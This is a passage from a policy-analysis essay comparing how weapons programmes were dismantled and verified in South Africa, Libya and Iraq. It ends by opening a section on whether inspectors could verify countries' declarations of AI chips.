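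The doubt about the nerve agent VX was over how much Iraq had produced. Iraq declared no production until 1995, then about a quarter of a tonne, and by 1996 a total of 3.9 tonnes. In UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), 15 outside experts and three UNSCOM specialists saw no technical reason why Iraq should have failed to make VX on a large scale, and estimated that it could have made 50 to 100 tonnes before 1991. This was an estimate of capacity, since nobody had found such a quantity or a record of it. Iraq's stock lists for 1990 did not mention VX. The experts' preparatory note first cites this as support for Iraq's account, then as an inconsistency, because the lists should have included the VX that Iraq admitted making.

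For chemical and biological munitions, UNSCOM's confidence depended largely on whether Iraq had handed them over. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme* accounts for the 127,941 filled and empty munitions that Iraq said it had in January 1991:

| What Iraq said had happened | Munitions | What UNSCOM could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the war | 56,281 | Nearly all accounted for |
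| Destroyed in the war | 41,998 | About 34,000 accepted as destroyed; 550 mustard shells missing |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | 29,662 | About 13,660 accepted as destroyed; 15,900 empty munitions and about 100 filled with biological agents unaccounted for |

Most of the 15,900 were empty rockets that Iraq said it had melted. Iraq showed inspectors the ingots, but they could not determine from them how many rockets it had melted.

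### How governments read the open accounts

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for proving its own account. Iraq's proposal would have rewarded any state that hid its weapons well. But UNSCOM's rule was also flawed, because Iraq might have had no proof if it really had destroyed both the weapons and the papers.

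In October 1997, UNSCOM's main open questions included the special warheads, the 550 mustard shells and VX, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British government's inquiry into the Iraq War. The excavations largely settled the number of special warheads, but most of the other questions were still open when inspectors left in 1998 and when they returned in late 2002.

Iraq finally handed over the air force document. On 27 January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that it left 6,500 bombs unexplained, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Nine days later the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated both figures to the Council, along with the 550 shells, as part of the American case against Iraq. On 14 February Blix cautioned against jumping to the conclusion that the unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he could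 not exclude the possibility.

American officials also used Kamel's defection selectively. President George W. Bush cited Kamel in a televised speech in October 2002. According to the American news program Democracy Now!, Newsweek later obtained the record of Kamel's 1995 interview, in which he said that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, much as Kamel had said. UNSCOM's and UNMOVIC's calculations were mostly sound, but it was a mistake to treat the most Iraq could have kept as a good estimate of what it did keep.

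The mistake was understandable because a similar gap in Iraq's account of its growth medium had helped expose its biological weapons program. Such a gap is a good reason to keep looking, but inspectors cannot tell from it alone whether a weapon is hidden or a record is lost.

The open accounts were also only part of the reason for the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, describes two schools of thought: one holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its supposed links to terrorists, the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, better records might not have prevented the invasion. An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, which falls within the first school, argues that the main motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons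 were the one area where inspectors had no disarmament issues left to resolve. Gaps in the chemical and biological accounts could have influenced that fear only indirectly, by making Iraq's denials harder to believe.

### Why Iraq did not clear its name

One explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. He had given up the weapons to get the sanctions lifted, but he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. The Iraq Survey Group gave a similar account, based on interviews with captured officials: Saddam was trying to satisfy the UN and deter Iran at the same time, and he never resolved the contradiction. When Kamel told Ekeus that "our main worry was Iran", he was explaining why Iraq had at first kept some missiles and chemical weapons, not why it might later have pretended to have them. And after March 1992, Iraq kept insisting in public that it had destroyed everything, which is hard to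 reconcile with a bluff.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraqi leaders' earlier lies had trapped them. Each new admission would show that Iraq had been cheating and make the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial would also keep the sanctions in place. The leaders had some reason to doubt that honesty would end the sanctions, because Resolution 687 did not lift them automatically once Iraq complied, and the countries that had just fought Iraq had a large say in the decision. By October 1991, the CIA had concluded that Iraq was obstructing inspectors mainly to preserve its future options. Braut-Hegghammer considers this a sensible judgement at the time, but says that the agency never seriously revisited it.

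She also found that the leaders could not control their own officials. When Saddam decided to give the inspectors everything they asked for, ministers spent hours trying to convince their staff that the order was genuine. Some people still kept documents at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. Even senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons.

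Kelley rejects the idea that Iraq was deliberately ambiguous about nuclear work, and denies that it was ambiguous on the subject in 2002. His view is compatible with a bluff about chemical weapons, which Iraq had used against Iran, but it means that a bluff cannot explain why the American government believed Iraq had a nuclear program.

Braut-Hegghammer's account best fits the last months before the war, when Saddam ordered full cooperation with inspectors, which a leader who wanted to keep Iran guessing would not have done. The evidence for the early 1990s is more mixed. Iraq was hiding blueprints and engine parts as well as embarrassing facts, so the CIA's suspicion was at least partly right. After his capture, Saddam told his American interrogators that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When they asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything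 at the start, he said only that it was a very good question.

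## What Iraq rebuilt and what decayed after inspectors left

Resolution 687 required inspectors to destroy Iraq's weapons plants and to make sure that Iraq did not replace them. The second task had no end date. Iraq could legally keep its remaining factories, machine tools and trained people, so inspectors had to check how it used them.

### The monitoring system

The Security Council approved monitoring plans in October 1991, but Iraq did not accept them until November 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's inspection chronology, *Iraq*. Inspectors then toured dual-use sites and recorded what each one had and what it was for. They tagged important equipment, installed cameras and other sensors, and from 1994 kept teams in Baghdad that could visit sites without notice. Iraq had to report on its activities every six months, and the inspectors compared these reports with the tags,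 the video and what they saw themselves.

In 1996 the UN added a system for tracking imports. Iraq could still buy some dual-use goods abroad, but the UN had to be notified of them. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors checked border posts, customs offices and trading companies, then visited the Iraqi organizations that were supposed to be using the goods. By 1998 the monitoring centre in Baghdad had up to 100 staff.

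The IAEA's Action Team made about 1,500 visits and interviews between 1994 and 1998, by Kelley's count. Most were at places with no nuclear material, such as chemical plants and machine-tool factories. The team kept a register of machine tools all over Iraq. Its inspectors returned often to check serial numbers and assess whether each machine was still used for ordinary work.

The monitoring system was best at detecting changes to items already listed. If a tagged lathe disappeared, inspectors would probably find out on their next visit. Monitoring also seems to have discouraged some banned work. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq tried to hide several prohibited missile projects in 1992 and 1993 and halted them once monitoring was fully running.

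The Arms Control Association records a secret Iraqi operation to obtain banned missile gyroscopes, which came to light in November 1995. UNMOVIC therefore understates Iraq's banned missile work when it says the work took place only between 1999 and 2002. Small undeclared sites could escape notice for much longer. The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004), who reported the Iraq Survey Group's findings to the US director of central intelligence, describes a network of secret laboratories that Iraq's intelligence service ran from 1991 to 2003 and never declared to the UN. The service used them to test poisons, mainly for its own operations.

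Monitoring also led Iraq to set up its own national system for tracking dual-use equipment. The Survey Group noted that the government could have used this system to move key equipment into banned work quickly.

### How monitoring ended

Iraq's main incentive to cooperate was the prospect of an end to sanctions. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States opposed lifting them automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association reads her as implying that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, which removed the incentive.

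On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections, and on 31 October it stopped the monitoring too. Two weeks later, under the threat of air strikes, it briefly resumed cooperation. Butler withdrew the inspectors on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of bombing, and Iraq declared during the bombing that inspections were finished. The inspectors left and Iraq did not let them back in, so Kelley's statement that Iraq threw them out is not quite accurate.

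For almost four years, the IAEA could visit only declared nuclear material. It studied satellite images of the rest of the country but did not consider them a substitute for inspections. Kelley says governments gave the agency almost no information.

These years were an accidental test of how irreversible the dismantlement had been. The test was imperfect because sanctions still limited what Iraq could buy, although Iraq had been selling oil under a UN program since late 1996 and illegally diverted some of the money. Its leaders also still hoped to end the sanctions, which gave them a reason not to rebuild some things even if they could.

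Iraq let the inspectors return in November 2002, as the United States threatened to invade. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) counts 731 inspections by UNMOVIC at 411 sites and 237 by the IAEA at 148 sites before the inspectors left again in March 2003.

### Missiles

Iraq had rebuilt more of its missile program than of any other weapons program. Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Security Council on 27 January that Iraq had refurbished its missile factories and repaired several casting chambers, large vessels used to make solid-fuel rocket motors. UNSCOM had supervised the chambers' destruction because Iraq intended to use them for the Badr-2000, a banned missile. A panel of foreign experts convened by UNMOVIC found that the repaired chambers could still produce motors for missiles with ranges well above 150 kilometres. Blix (2003),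 in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, therefore announced that the chambers were still banned.

Repairing the chambers alone did not give Iraq a longer-range missile, because it had not yet solved the harder problem of producing the propellant to fill them. According to UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003), inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had used the chambers to make larger motors. The monitoring rules limited propellant mixers to 210 litres, and the new mixers Iraq had built complied. Even the motor of the Al Fatah, which had a declared range of 144 kilometres, needed five separate batches of propellant, and Iraq was still having trouble making good motors this way.

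The Al Samoud 2 was further along, and Iraq had already given some to its army. The missile used engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. In 1994 UNSCOM had told Iraq to keep its missiles narrower than 600 millimetres, and in 1997 it had prohibited the use of certain anti-aircraft engines in ballistic missiles. Iraq nevertheless widened the Al Samoud beyond the 600-millimetre limit and imported about 380 of the engines in breach of the sanctions. It kept importing missile goods illegally into December 2002, after the inspectors had returned.

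Iraq itself declared the test flights in which the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, the longest covering 183 kilometres. It told Blix that the finished version would stay within the limit. But experts from six countries concluded unanimously that both declared versions could exceed it, which meant the missile was banned.

The excess was modest, and the missile's range was still far short of the Al Hussein's. UNMOVIC looked for signs that Iraq was working on a much longer-range version of the Al Samoud 2 and found no direct evidence of one, although some items were still unexplained when the inspectors left. It also thought Iraq was unlikely to produce a larger engine soon, because Iraq had struggled to make even the SA-2 engine. In four years, Iraq had made steady progress from what it had been allowed to keep but had not regained what it lost in 1991.

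### The second destruction

According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the commission ordered Iraq on 21 February to start destroying the missiles and the casting chambers by 1 March. Iraq met the deadline. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) described the destruction to the Council as substantial and reported that, by 7 March, workers had destroyed 34 missiles and two casting chambers, and had melted the remains of the chambers or set them in concrete.

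The inspectors left before the work was finished, and the final counts of destroyed missiles differ. The IAEA's *News Update on Iraq Inspections* (2003) gives 72 destroyed by 17 March. Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) gives 50 of the 75 that Iraq had declared as deployed. The figures are consistent if the other 22 destroyed missiles had not been deployed. Some may not have been, since the 34 destroyed by 7 March included four training missiles.

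Inspectors had destroyed most of the missiles, but Blix reported that half of the warheads and 98 percent of the engines were still intact. Iraq had imported the engines because it found them hard to make, so they were probably the slowest part of the missile to replace.

### Repaired chemical equipment

Iraq had also repaired chemical processing equipment that UNSCOM had destroyed. It installed the equipment at a civilian plant in Fallujah to make chlorine and phenols, which have many industrial uses. Iraq declared both the repair and the installation. Arms Control Today reports that inspectors confirmed eight pieces were there and that UNMOVIC decided Iraq should destroy them, but nobody had done so when the inspectors left.

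Under the test the IAEA had used in South Africa, an item counts as destroyed if repairing it would be no faster or cheaper than replacing it. Whether the equipment Iraq repaired had been destroyed in this sense therefore depends on how easily Iraq could get replacements. A company that could order a new reactor vessel from abroad would have little reason to repair one that inspectors had cut up. Iraq was under sanctions and evidently found the repair worth the trouble.

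### The nuclear program

Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons program. The IAEA had found no evidence of a revival by 17 March 2003, although it had not had time to complete its review. Kelley wrote twenty years later that Iraq had renewed or started nothing significant.

The IAEA had several independent kinds of evidence:

- All the critical machine tools that inspectors had tagged before 1998 were still there. A few sites had new tools, and a few others had repaired old ones, but Iraq's industry as a whole had badly deteriorated.
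- The uranium that Iraq had been allowed to keep was still under seal, and inspectors who weighed and measured it in December 2002 found no discrepancies.
- Samples from Iraq's rivers showed no sign of secret nuclear work. The method was sensitive enough to pick up the radioactive substances that Iraqi doctors were using legally.
- Inspectors copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and factory purchasing departments. Kelley says that these records helped to refute foreign claims of an active program.

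The IAEA also investigated two accusations. Iraq had tried to buy large quantities of strong aluminium tubes, which some suspected were for centrifuges, but all the evidence the inspectors found pointed to artillery rockets. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger turned out to be forgeries.

Iraq's nuclear expertise had declined along with its equipment. Iraq gave the IAEA a list of 430 key people from the old program and their current workplaces. Fewer than a third of the people in the 1987 to 1991 centrifuge group still worked at its successor company, and the IAEA concluded that the group's core had largely broken up.

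The Iraq Survey Group likewise concluded that Saddam had ended the program in 1991 and that its expertise had decayed since. According to the group, the government tried to prevent this by stopping former nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and by giving them large pay rises in the late 1990s. The IAEA's figures suggest that many changed jobs anyway, or that the government itself moved them to other work. Even those who stayed had gone twelve years without building a centrifuge. The decay supports Ritchie's argument that practical knowledge fades when nobody uses it.

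It is harder to say how far the dismantlement itself prevented a revival, because there is little sign that Iraq attempted one. Rebuilding would have been slow, and Iraq would have had a good chance of being caught, but nobody knows how far it would have got.

### How quickly Iraq could have resumed

For chemical weapons, the Survey Group estimated that in 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Iraq's first effort had taken about ten years. Army officers proposed the first laboratory work in 1971. A research foundation set up by the intelligence service failed and closed in 1978, and Iraq made its first large batches, 85 tons in all, in 1981 and 1982.

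The difference was mostly due to people. The government still employed experienced researchers, production managers and weapons specialists from the old program, and Iraqi engineers were good at making do with the equipment they had. The government had also built new civilian chemical plants since the mid-1990s. But the industry as a whole was still weaker than before 1991, and the Survey Group could not determine whether the government had organized it with weapons in mind.

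Nerve agent would have taken longer. One former Iraqi expert thought Iraq could produce significant quantities within two years if it could import the necessary ingredients. The group found no credible sign that Iraq had tried to buy them in bulk. The slowest step would therefore have been buying the ingredients abroad, which import monitoring was designed to catch.

The group's shortest estimate was for biological weapons. It judged that Iraq could have set up an elementary program within a few weeks to a few months of deciding to, but found no indication that Iraq was planning one. An elementary program would have been far smaller than Al Hakam, but Iraq could have run it with ordinary laboratory equipment and a few trained people.

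### What Saddam intended

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam always intended to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran and helped keep the coalition from advancing on Baghdad in 1991.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than its confident wording suggests. The group found no written plan for reviving the weapons programs. It relied largely on captured officials, who described what they had understood from Saddam's occasional remarks and had an obvious interest in pleasing their interrogators and blaming him. Saddam may well have wanted the weapons back, but this evidence does not establish that he had decided to restart the programs.

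The physical evidence was also incomplete. Officials or looters had emptied many of the intelligence service's sites before the group arrived. At a few military depots, the group found hardware that might have come from experimental chemical munitions, but could not date it. It also had far more captured documents than it could translate in full. Its estimates of how long rebuilding would take are more reliable than its account of Saddam's intentions, because they depend mainly on which plants, chemicals and skills Iraq had. But the estimates are still informed judgements, and the one for nerve agent came from a single witness.

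### The looting of 2003

The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began the next day. When the government collapsed in April, looters stripped factories and laboratories across the country, including many where the UN had tagged equipment. UNMOVIC offered to return but was never able to.

In October 2004 the IAEA told the Security Council that satellite images showed widespread and apparently systematic dismantling at Iraq's former nuclear sites. Entire buildings that had held precision machine tools were gone. That month, Iraq's interim government reported that about 340 tonnes of high explosives were missing from Al Qa Qaa, some of which had been under IAEA seal. UNMOVIC traced SA-2 engines, the type used in the Al Samoud 2, to scrapyards in the Netherlands and Jordan.

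The looting probably lengthened Iraq's own rebuild time, since the state lost machines it would have needed. But those machines had been in known places, where inspectors could count them, and now they could be anywhere. The inspectors still had the serial numbers, which would help identify a machine only once somebody found it.

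## What made dismantlement last in the three countries

None of the three countries has restarted its nuclear weapons program, although Iraq rebuilt part of its missile industry and repaired some chemical equipment. The table compares what had happened to each part of the programs by the time the main dismantling ended, in 1993 in South Africa, 2004 in Libya and 1998 in Iraq. The last row covers the years that followed.

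| Part | South Africa, nuclear | Libya, nuclear | Iraq, nuclear | Iraq, chemical, biological and missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Bomb uranium kept, under seal | Removed, except yellowcake | HEU removed; natural uranium kept | Declared stocks destroyed; some amounts unknown |
| Equipment | Bomb parts destroyed; dual-use machines kept | Removed | Enrichment machines destroyed; dual-use machines kept | Much destroyed; many dual-use machines kept |
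| Buildings | Kept, for other work | Kept | Mostly destroyed | Some destroyed, many kept |
| Designs and records | Mostly destroyed | Originals removed; copies unknown | Many removed; some kept in hiding | Some removed; rest unknown |
| People | Kept, but scattered | Kept | Kept, but scattered by 2003 | Kept |
| Suppliers | Unknown | Khan's network destroyed; one uranium source unknown | Mostly removed, by sanctions | Partly kept, despite sanctions |
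| Motive | Removed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably kept |
| Later monitoring | Kept for uranium | Kept for uranium | Mostly removed, 1998 to 2002 | Removed, 1998 to 2002 |

Kelley attributes the different treatment of uranium to how much other governments trusted each country. Those governments let South Africa keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, but the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride from Libya. The IAEA did not make these decisions, since its rules let any state that complies with its safeguards agreement hold weapon-grade uranium.

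The three countries are hard to compare because governments took the most from those they expected to cheat. South Africa kept its bomb uranium and has caused the least trouble, so removal can look pointless even if it helped.

### Rebuild time

If physical losses explain why dismantlement lasted, only the programs that were quick to rebuild should have come back. Iraq is the fairest test, because one government ran four programs under the same sanctions and the same four years without inspectors. The missile program had kept the most and recovered the most, while the nuclear program, which had lost its enrichment machines, did not restart.

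Dismantlement can last even when rebuilding would not take long. Iraq could have resumed chemical and biological weapons work within months, yet the Iraq Survey Group found no new stockpile of either kind. South Africa could probably have built a crude nuclear device in about a year, but it has not done so in the more than thirty years since it dismantled its program.

The law may also explain why Iraq's missile program revived. Iraq could legally build short-range missiles, so its engineers could do most of the work openly. They had no such legal cover for work on nerve agent or anthrax.

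Libya and Iraq's nuclear program are consistent with the idea that a long rebuild time prevents a revival. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) reproduces figures from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on 18 countries that had taken an interest in centrifuges. Only seven produced enriched uranium, after an average of 14 years. Sagan warns against using such averages as forecasts, because they mix advanced industrial states with poorer ones and because export controls have tightened over time. Even so, an Iraqi effort that began when the inspectors left in 1998 would probably have been far from finished in 2003. Inspectors might still have detected its early stages, but they found no sign of them.

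### Motive, and the research on hedging

South Africa kept its bomb uranium and never used it for weapons again, most likely because the outside threat had faded and apartheid was ending. *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) draws on dozens of interviews with South African nuclear policymakers to examine the roles of security, organizational politics and international pressure. Several of these conditions changed within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

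Research on other countries that stopped short of the bomb also supports this political explanation. In *Never Say Never Again*, an early study, the scholar Ariel Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear powers forecast in the 1960s never appeared. He mainly credited the United States with creating a political climate that encouraged restraint, but he warned that some states might later abandon that restraint.

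Levite also described a strategy he called nuclear hedging, which lies between pursuing a weapon and rolling a program back. A hedging state develops the means to build a weapon but holds off building one. He concluded that delay is the key to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. If a state would need several years to rebuild its program, that delay is useful largely because its leaders and the threats it faces may change in the meantime, and with them its motive to rebuild.

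Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, distinguish hedging from latency and threshold status, which people often confuse with it. A latent state has acquired relevant technology without planning a weapons option, and they put it roughly two years or more from a weapon. A hedging state has deliberately created that option and is more than six months from a weapon. A threshold state could have a device within three to six months of deciding to build one. South Africa in 1993 could have rebuilt a bomb about as quickly as a hedging state could build one, so an observer who measured only that time would have misjudged it. It showed no sign of planning to build a bomb, and its intentions were those of a latent state.

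Observers have made that mistake before. According to Sagan, *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, listed nine countries as having the material to make a bomb within a year: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Only South Africa went on to build one. The study put another fifteen countries four years away. Of those, Pakistan later built a bomb, and Israel probably already had one. The countries that seemed closest to a bomb were therefore no more likely to build one than those further away, although the numbers are small and most of the nine were American allies.

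Counts covering more countries also suggest that most countries with the means to build nuclear weapons have not done so. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) identifies 32 countries that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Ten of them obtained nuclear weapons, 17 had a weapons program but never got a bomb, and five never had a weapons program. Just over two-thirds therefore never obtained nuclear weapons. Figures from a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, cited in a review from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, imply almost the same proportion, 23 out of 33.

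In a 2007 study that Sagan reviews, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found instead that countries with more latent capability were more likely to start a weapons program. Sagan objects that they measured capability by things like acid production and car manufacturing and gave too little weight to enriched uranium and plutonium. By their measure, South Africa lacked the full capability to build a bomb in 2001, although it had already built six and still held an estimated 450 to 600 kilograms of HEU. A better measure might still show a correlation, but that would not prove that capability leads to weapons. Whitlark and Mehta find that countries acquire the technology largely for security reasons, and a government that feels threatened may want both the technology and the bomb.

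These studies mostly concern countries that might build a first bomb. South Africa is the only country to have dismantled an arsenal it built itself, so the evidence on whether such a country will rearm comes from a single case.

A state that did not rearm may still have wanted to, so claims about motive also need evidence besides the outcome. For South Africa there is some, because Liberman could interview the policymakers involved, although people may give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time. For Libya there is much less. The Stimson Center, an American research organization, describes Libya's rollback as "not durable on its own" and points to the collapse of Gaddafi's government in 2011. The collapse shows that giving up a nuclear program does not keep a government in power, but the dismantlement itself outlasted Gaddafi and two civil wars.

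Iraq is the clearest case against the political explanation. Saddam Hussein did not rebuild his chemical arsenal, even though he stayed in power, Iran was still a threat, and the Iraq Survey Group believed he meant to resume chemical weapons work one day. The explanation fits Iraq only if it is broadened to say that Saddam may have wanted the weapons but wanted an end to sanctions more. Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that analysts have often seen a determination to get nuclear weapons where there was little or none, which is a reason to doubt confident claims about what Saddam would have done next.

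### Continued monitoring

The best evidence that monitoring matters comes from Iraq's missile program. Iraq halted several banned projects once monitoring was fully running, then repaired its casting chambers after the inspectors left. However, it did not restart its nuclear program in those years, and it itself declared its repairs to chemical equipment. Sanctions also limited its imports, so it was still under some outside constraint without inspectors.

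South Africa provides a longer test. According to Kelley, the IAEA ended its special checks on the old weapons sites and equipment in 2004, because the machines had spread to other industries and the inspectors had better uses for their time. No revival has come to light since. Because the bomb uranium is still under safeguards, this shows only that the machines did not need monitoring.

Kelley writes that Libya stopped cooperating soon after the United States and Britain declared themselves satisfied and sanctions ended, because the government had got what it wanted. It did not use the reduced scrutiny to restart weapons work. But monitoring can achieve little when inspectors do not know where to look. Chemical weapons inspectors visited Libya regularly for years without finding the filled shells stored in desert depots.

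Monitoring therefore seems to have mattered most where a state had both a reason to rebuild and the parts to do it quickly, as Iraq did with missiles. There is little sign that monitoring was what made dismantlement last in South Africa, which had no reason to rebuild, or in Libya, which lacked the parts.

### Effort and certainty

Kelley estimates that nuclear inspectors spent about 3,000 person-days in the field in Iraq from 1991 to 1995, and about 30 on the weapons checks in each of the other two countries. The ratio of 100 to 1 is misleading because the Iraqi figure includes work on nuclear material. Inspectors in South Africa spent hundreds of additional person-days on the uranium accounts. If that work took 300 person-days, including it lowers the ratio for South Africa to about 9 to 1. But the Iraqi figure leaves out the dozens of UNSCOM staff who supplied vehicles, radios and medical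 care, while inspectors in South Africa rented cars and booked their own hotels.

The Iraqi account remained incomplete despite all that effort. Inspectors did not learn of the centrifuge parts in Mahdi Obeidi's garden until he handed them over. In 2014, some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul, apparently unknown to the IAEA's safeguards department. Kelley says that the agency had by then given Iraq its broader conclusion, but elsewhere in the same paper he says Iraq received only a weaker finding, that it had not diverted material from peaceful use.

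*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* attributes the difference between the missions to the inspected state's willingness to show that it had complied, and concludes that technical capability was never the limiting factor. This is mostly right. Iraq's cooperation in early 2003 let the IAEA establish within months that the nuclear program had ended, although the agency relied on a decade of earlier work. But the conclusion is too strong for South Africa. Its officials were willing to help but could not supply accurate measurements of the Y Plant's waste because nobody had ever made them.

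A country's willingness can also shorten an inspection without making the findings more certain, because inspectors who trust their hosts ask fewer questions. In Libya, the two weapons inspectors visited about 20 facilities, which their hosts had helped to choose. The inspectors may well have been right that Libya had done no work on a weapon, but 30 person-days of guided visits could not have ruled out such work.

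### Why destroying and proving can conflict

Burning weapon drawings means a state would take longer to rebuild, but it also destroys evidence that inspectors could use to check what the state used to have.

The conflict is mild for buildings and uranium, because inspectors can photograph and sample a factory before they blow it up and measure uranium before they ship it out. It is harder to resolve for records and unusual components, because inspectors could still use them to answer questions that nobody has thought to ask yet. With the papers South Africa burned, inspectors might have established when the bombs were really taken apart.

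One way to reduce the conflict is to put the evidence out of the state's reach without destroying it. Kelley reports that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, at first wanted the weapon drawings in Libya destroyed on the spot, but then agreed to send them to a nuclear-armed state, partly because they were legal evidence. This took the drawings away from Libya while still allowing experts to study them.

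Preserved evidence can leak, however. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office published captured Iraqi documents on its website. They included uncensored parts of a draft nuclear declaration, with sensitive information about bomb design that may still help others. The IAEA asked for the document to be taken down, but it isn't clear how many people had already copied it.

Inspectors must also be able to show that nobody has altered the evidence they keep. In early 2003 a French-led team made two bit-by-bit copies of each hard drive from Iraqi trading companies. It left one copy with the Iraqi government under an IAEA seal, so that Iraq could compare the two if it suspected tampering. The team also calculated a digital fingerprint, a value that changes if even one bit of the data changes. For weapon designs, a trusted third party would have to hold the second copy, since the aim is to leave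 the disarmed state without one.

Inspectors are sometimes still right to destroy a machine before studying it, as they may have been in Iraq in 1991. The case for doing so is stronger when they expect to have less time.

### Kelley's six lessons

Kelley draws six lessons from the inspections:

- Do not destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible.
- Do not give away rights under a mandate, because they are hard to recover.
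- Use inspectors with broad industrial experience.
- Protect sensitive information to the standard of classified work.
- Expect that some people will not accept a successful denuclearization.
- Protect the inspectors' integrity, because their credibility depends on it.

The three cases support the advice about evidence most strongly. Lost records and components weakened the accounts in both South Africa and Iraq, while Libya's equipment remained available for study. The cases support the advice about wide industrial experience nearly as strongly. An American dam engineer dispelled rumours that a construction site near Mosul hid nuclear work. Reports by the Iraqi program's safety department helped inspectors map the program's sites, because the department had provided firefighting at all of them. At Al Hakam, Iraq's biological weapons plant, a team reached the wrong conclusion because it confused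 safety equipment with the ability to make weapons.

The evidence that inspection rights helped dismantlement last is mixed. The IAEA has rarely used its power to demand a special inspection. Kelley counts two cases, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. He regrets that the agency stopped visiting Libya's missile factories, but no harm is known to have followed. Inspectors in Iraq regained the access they lost in 1998, but only after the threat of an invasion.

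Poor security hurt the inspectors. When UNSCOM interviewed the defector Hussein Kamel in 1995, he recognized its interpreter and said that the man worked for him. But secrecy hurt them too. The IAEA kept its South African files to itself and lost them, while its Iraqi files survived, with copies in New York and with the five permanent members of the Security Council. Inspectors who tighten security therefore also need to keep copies of their files in several safe places.

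Kelley supports the lesson about acceptance mainly by citing countries that refused to take nuclear material from Iraq and Libya. He gives stronger evidence elsewhere in his account, where he says that as late as 2003 the United States pressed the IAEA team to announce that issues remained unsettled, and chose minor ones that inspectors were unlikely ever to resolve. This is one participant's account, though he was unusually well placed to know.

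Kelley says that UNSCOM ruined its reputation by letting some missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their mandate. But the inspectors' integrity was not enough on its own. He reports no such scandal in the IAEA team, and its accurate findings still did not prevent the war.

### The limits of three cases

Three countries are too few to show whether motive, equipment or monitoring made dismantlement last, especially since these often changed together. Treating Iraq's programs as separate cases helps, but they had the same leader and faced the same sanctions and war.

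The sample also leaves out failures, which makes dismantlement look more reliable than it is. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* includes North Korea, where inspectors never managed to verify the country's first declaration and the government later tested nuclear weapons.

All three countries were much weaker than the governments that wanted them to disarm. The United States and its allies could impose or lift sanctions and threaten to invade, and none of the three could do anything comparable in return. A superpower would have far less to fear from refusing inspectors, and it could replace lost equipment from its own factories. Exposing foreign suppliers probably did the most to keep Libya from trying again, but it would hardly slow a superpower down.

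The United States and Russia have come closest to such inspections with the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They worked with the IAEA to design a way to verify reductions in their nuclear material, and tested "information barriers", machines that would confirm a fact about a weapon without revealing its design. According to Kelley, the two countries judged the risk of leaks to inspectors from non-nuclear countries too great. The participants declared the project a success but never put the method into practice.

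A large arsenal would also take longer to account for. South Africa's program was tiny, and the IAEA still took almost two decades to reach its broader conclusion. NSSPI, a nuclear security institute at Texas A&M University, expects any country that once had a robust nuclear deterrent to keep a very high capacity to rebuild one. Sagan asks whether states in a world without nuclear weapons could rearm in five days, five weeks, five months or five years. South Africa was the only one of the three countries that had built a bomb, and the rough estimate that it would need a year to rearm is for a country that had made a handful of simple devices.

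## Could inspectors know that a country had declared all its AI computing power?

Suppose several countries agreed to stop or limit frontier AI training, and each declared the specialized chips it owned. Inspectors could visit the declared data centers and count the chips, but they would find it much harder to establish that no country had undeclared chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, finds that governments could already verify some AI agreements, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. It finds that they could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

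### Why chips are the thing to count

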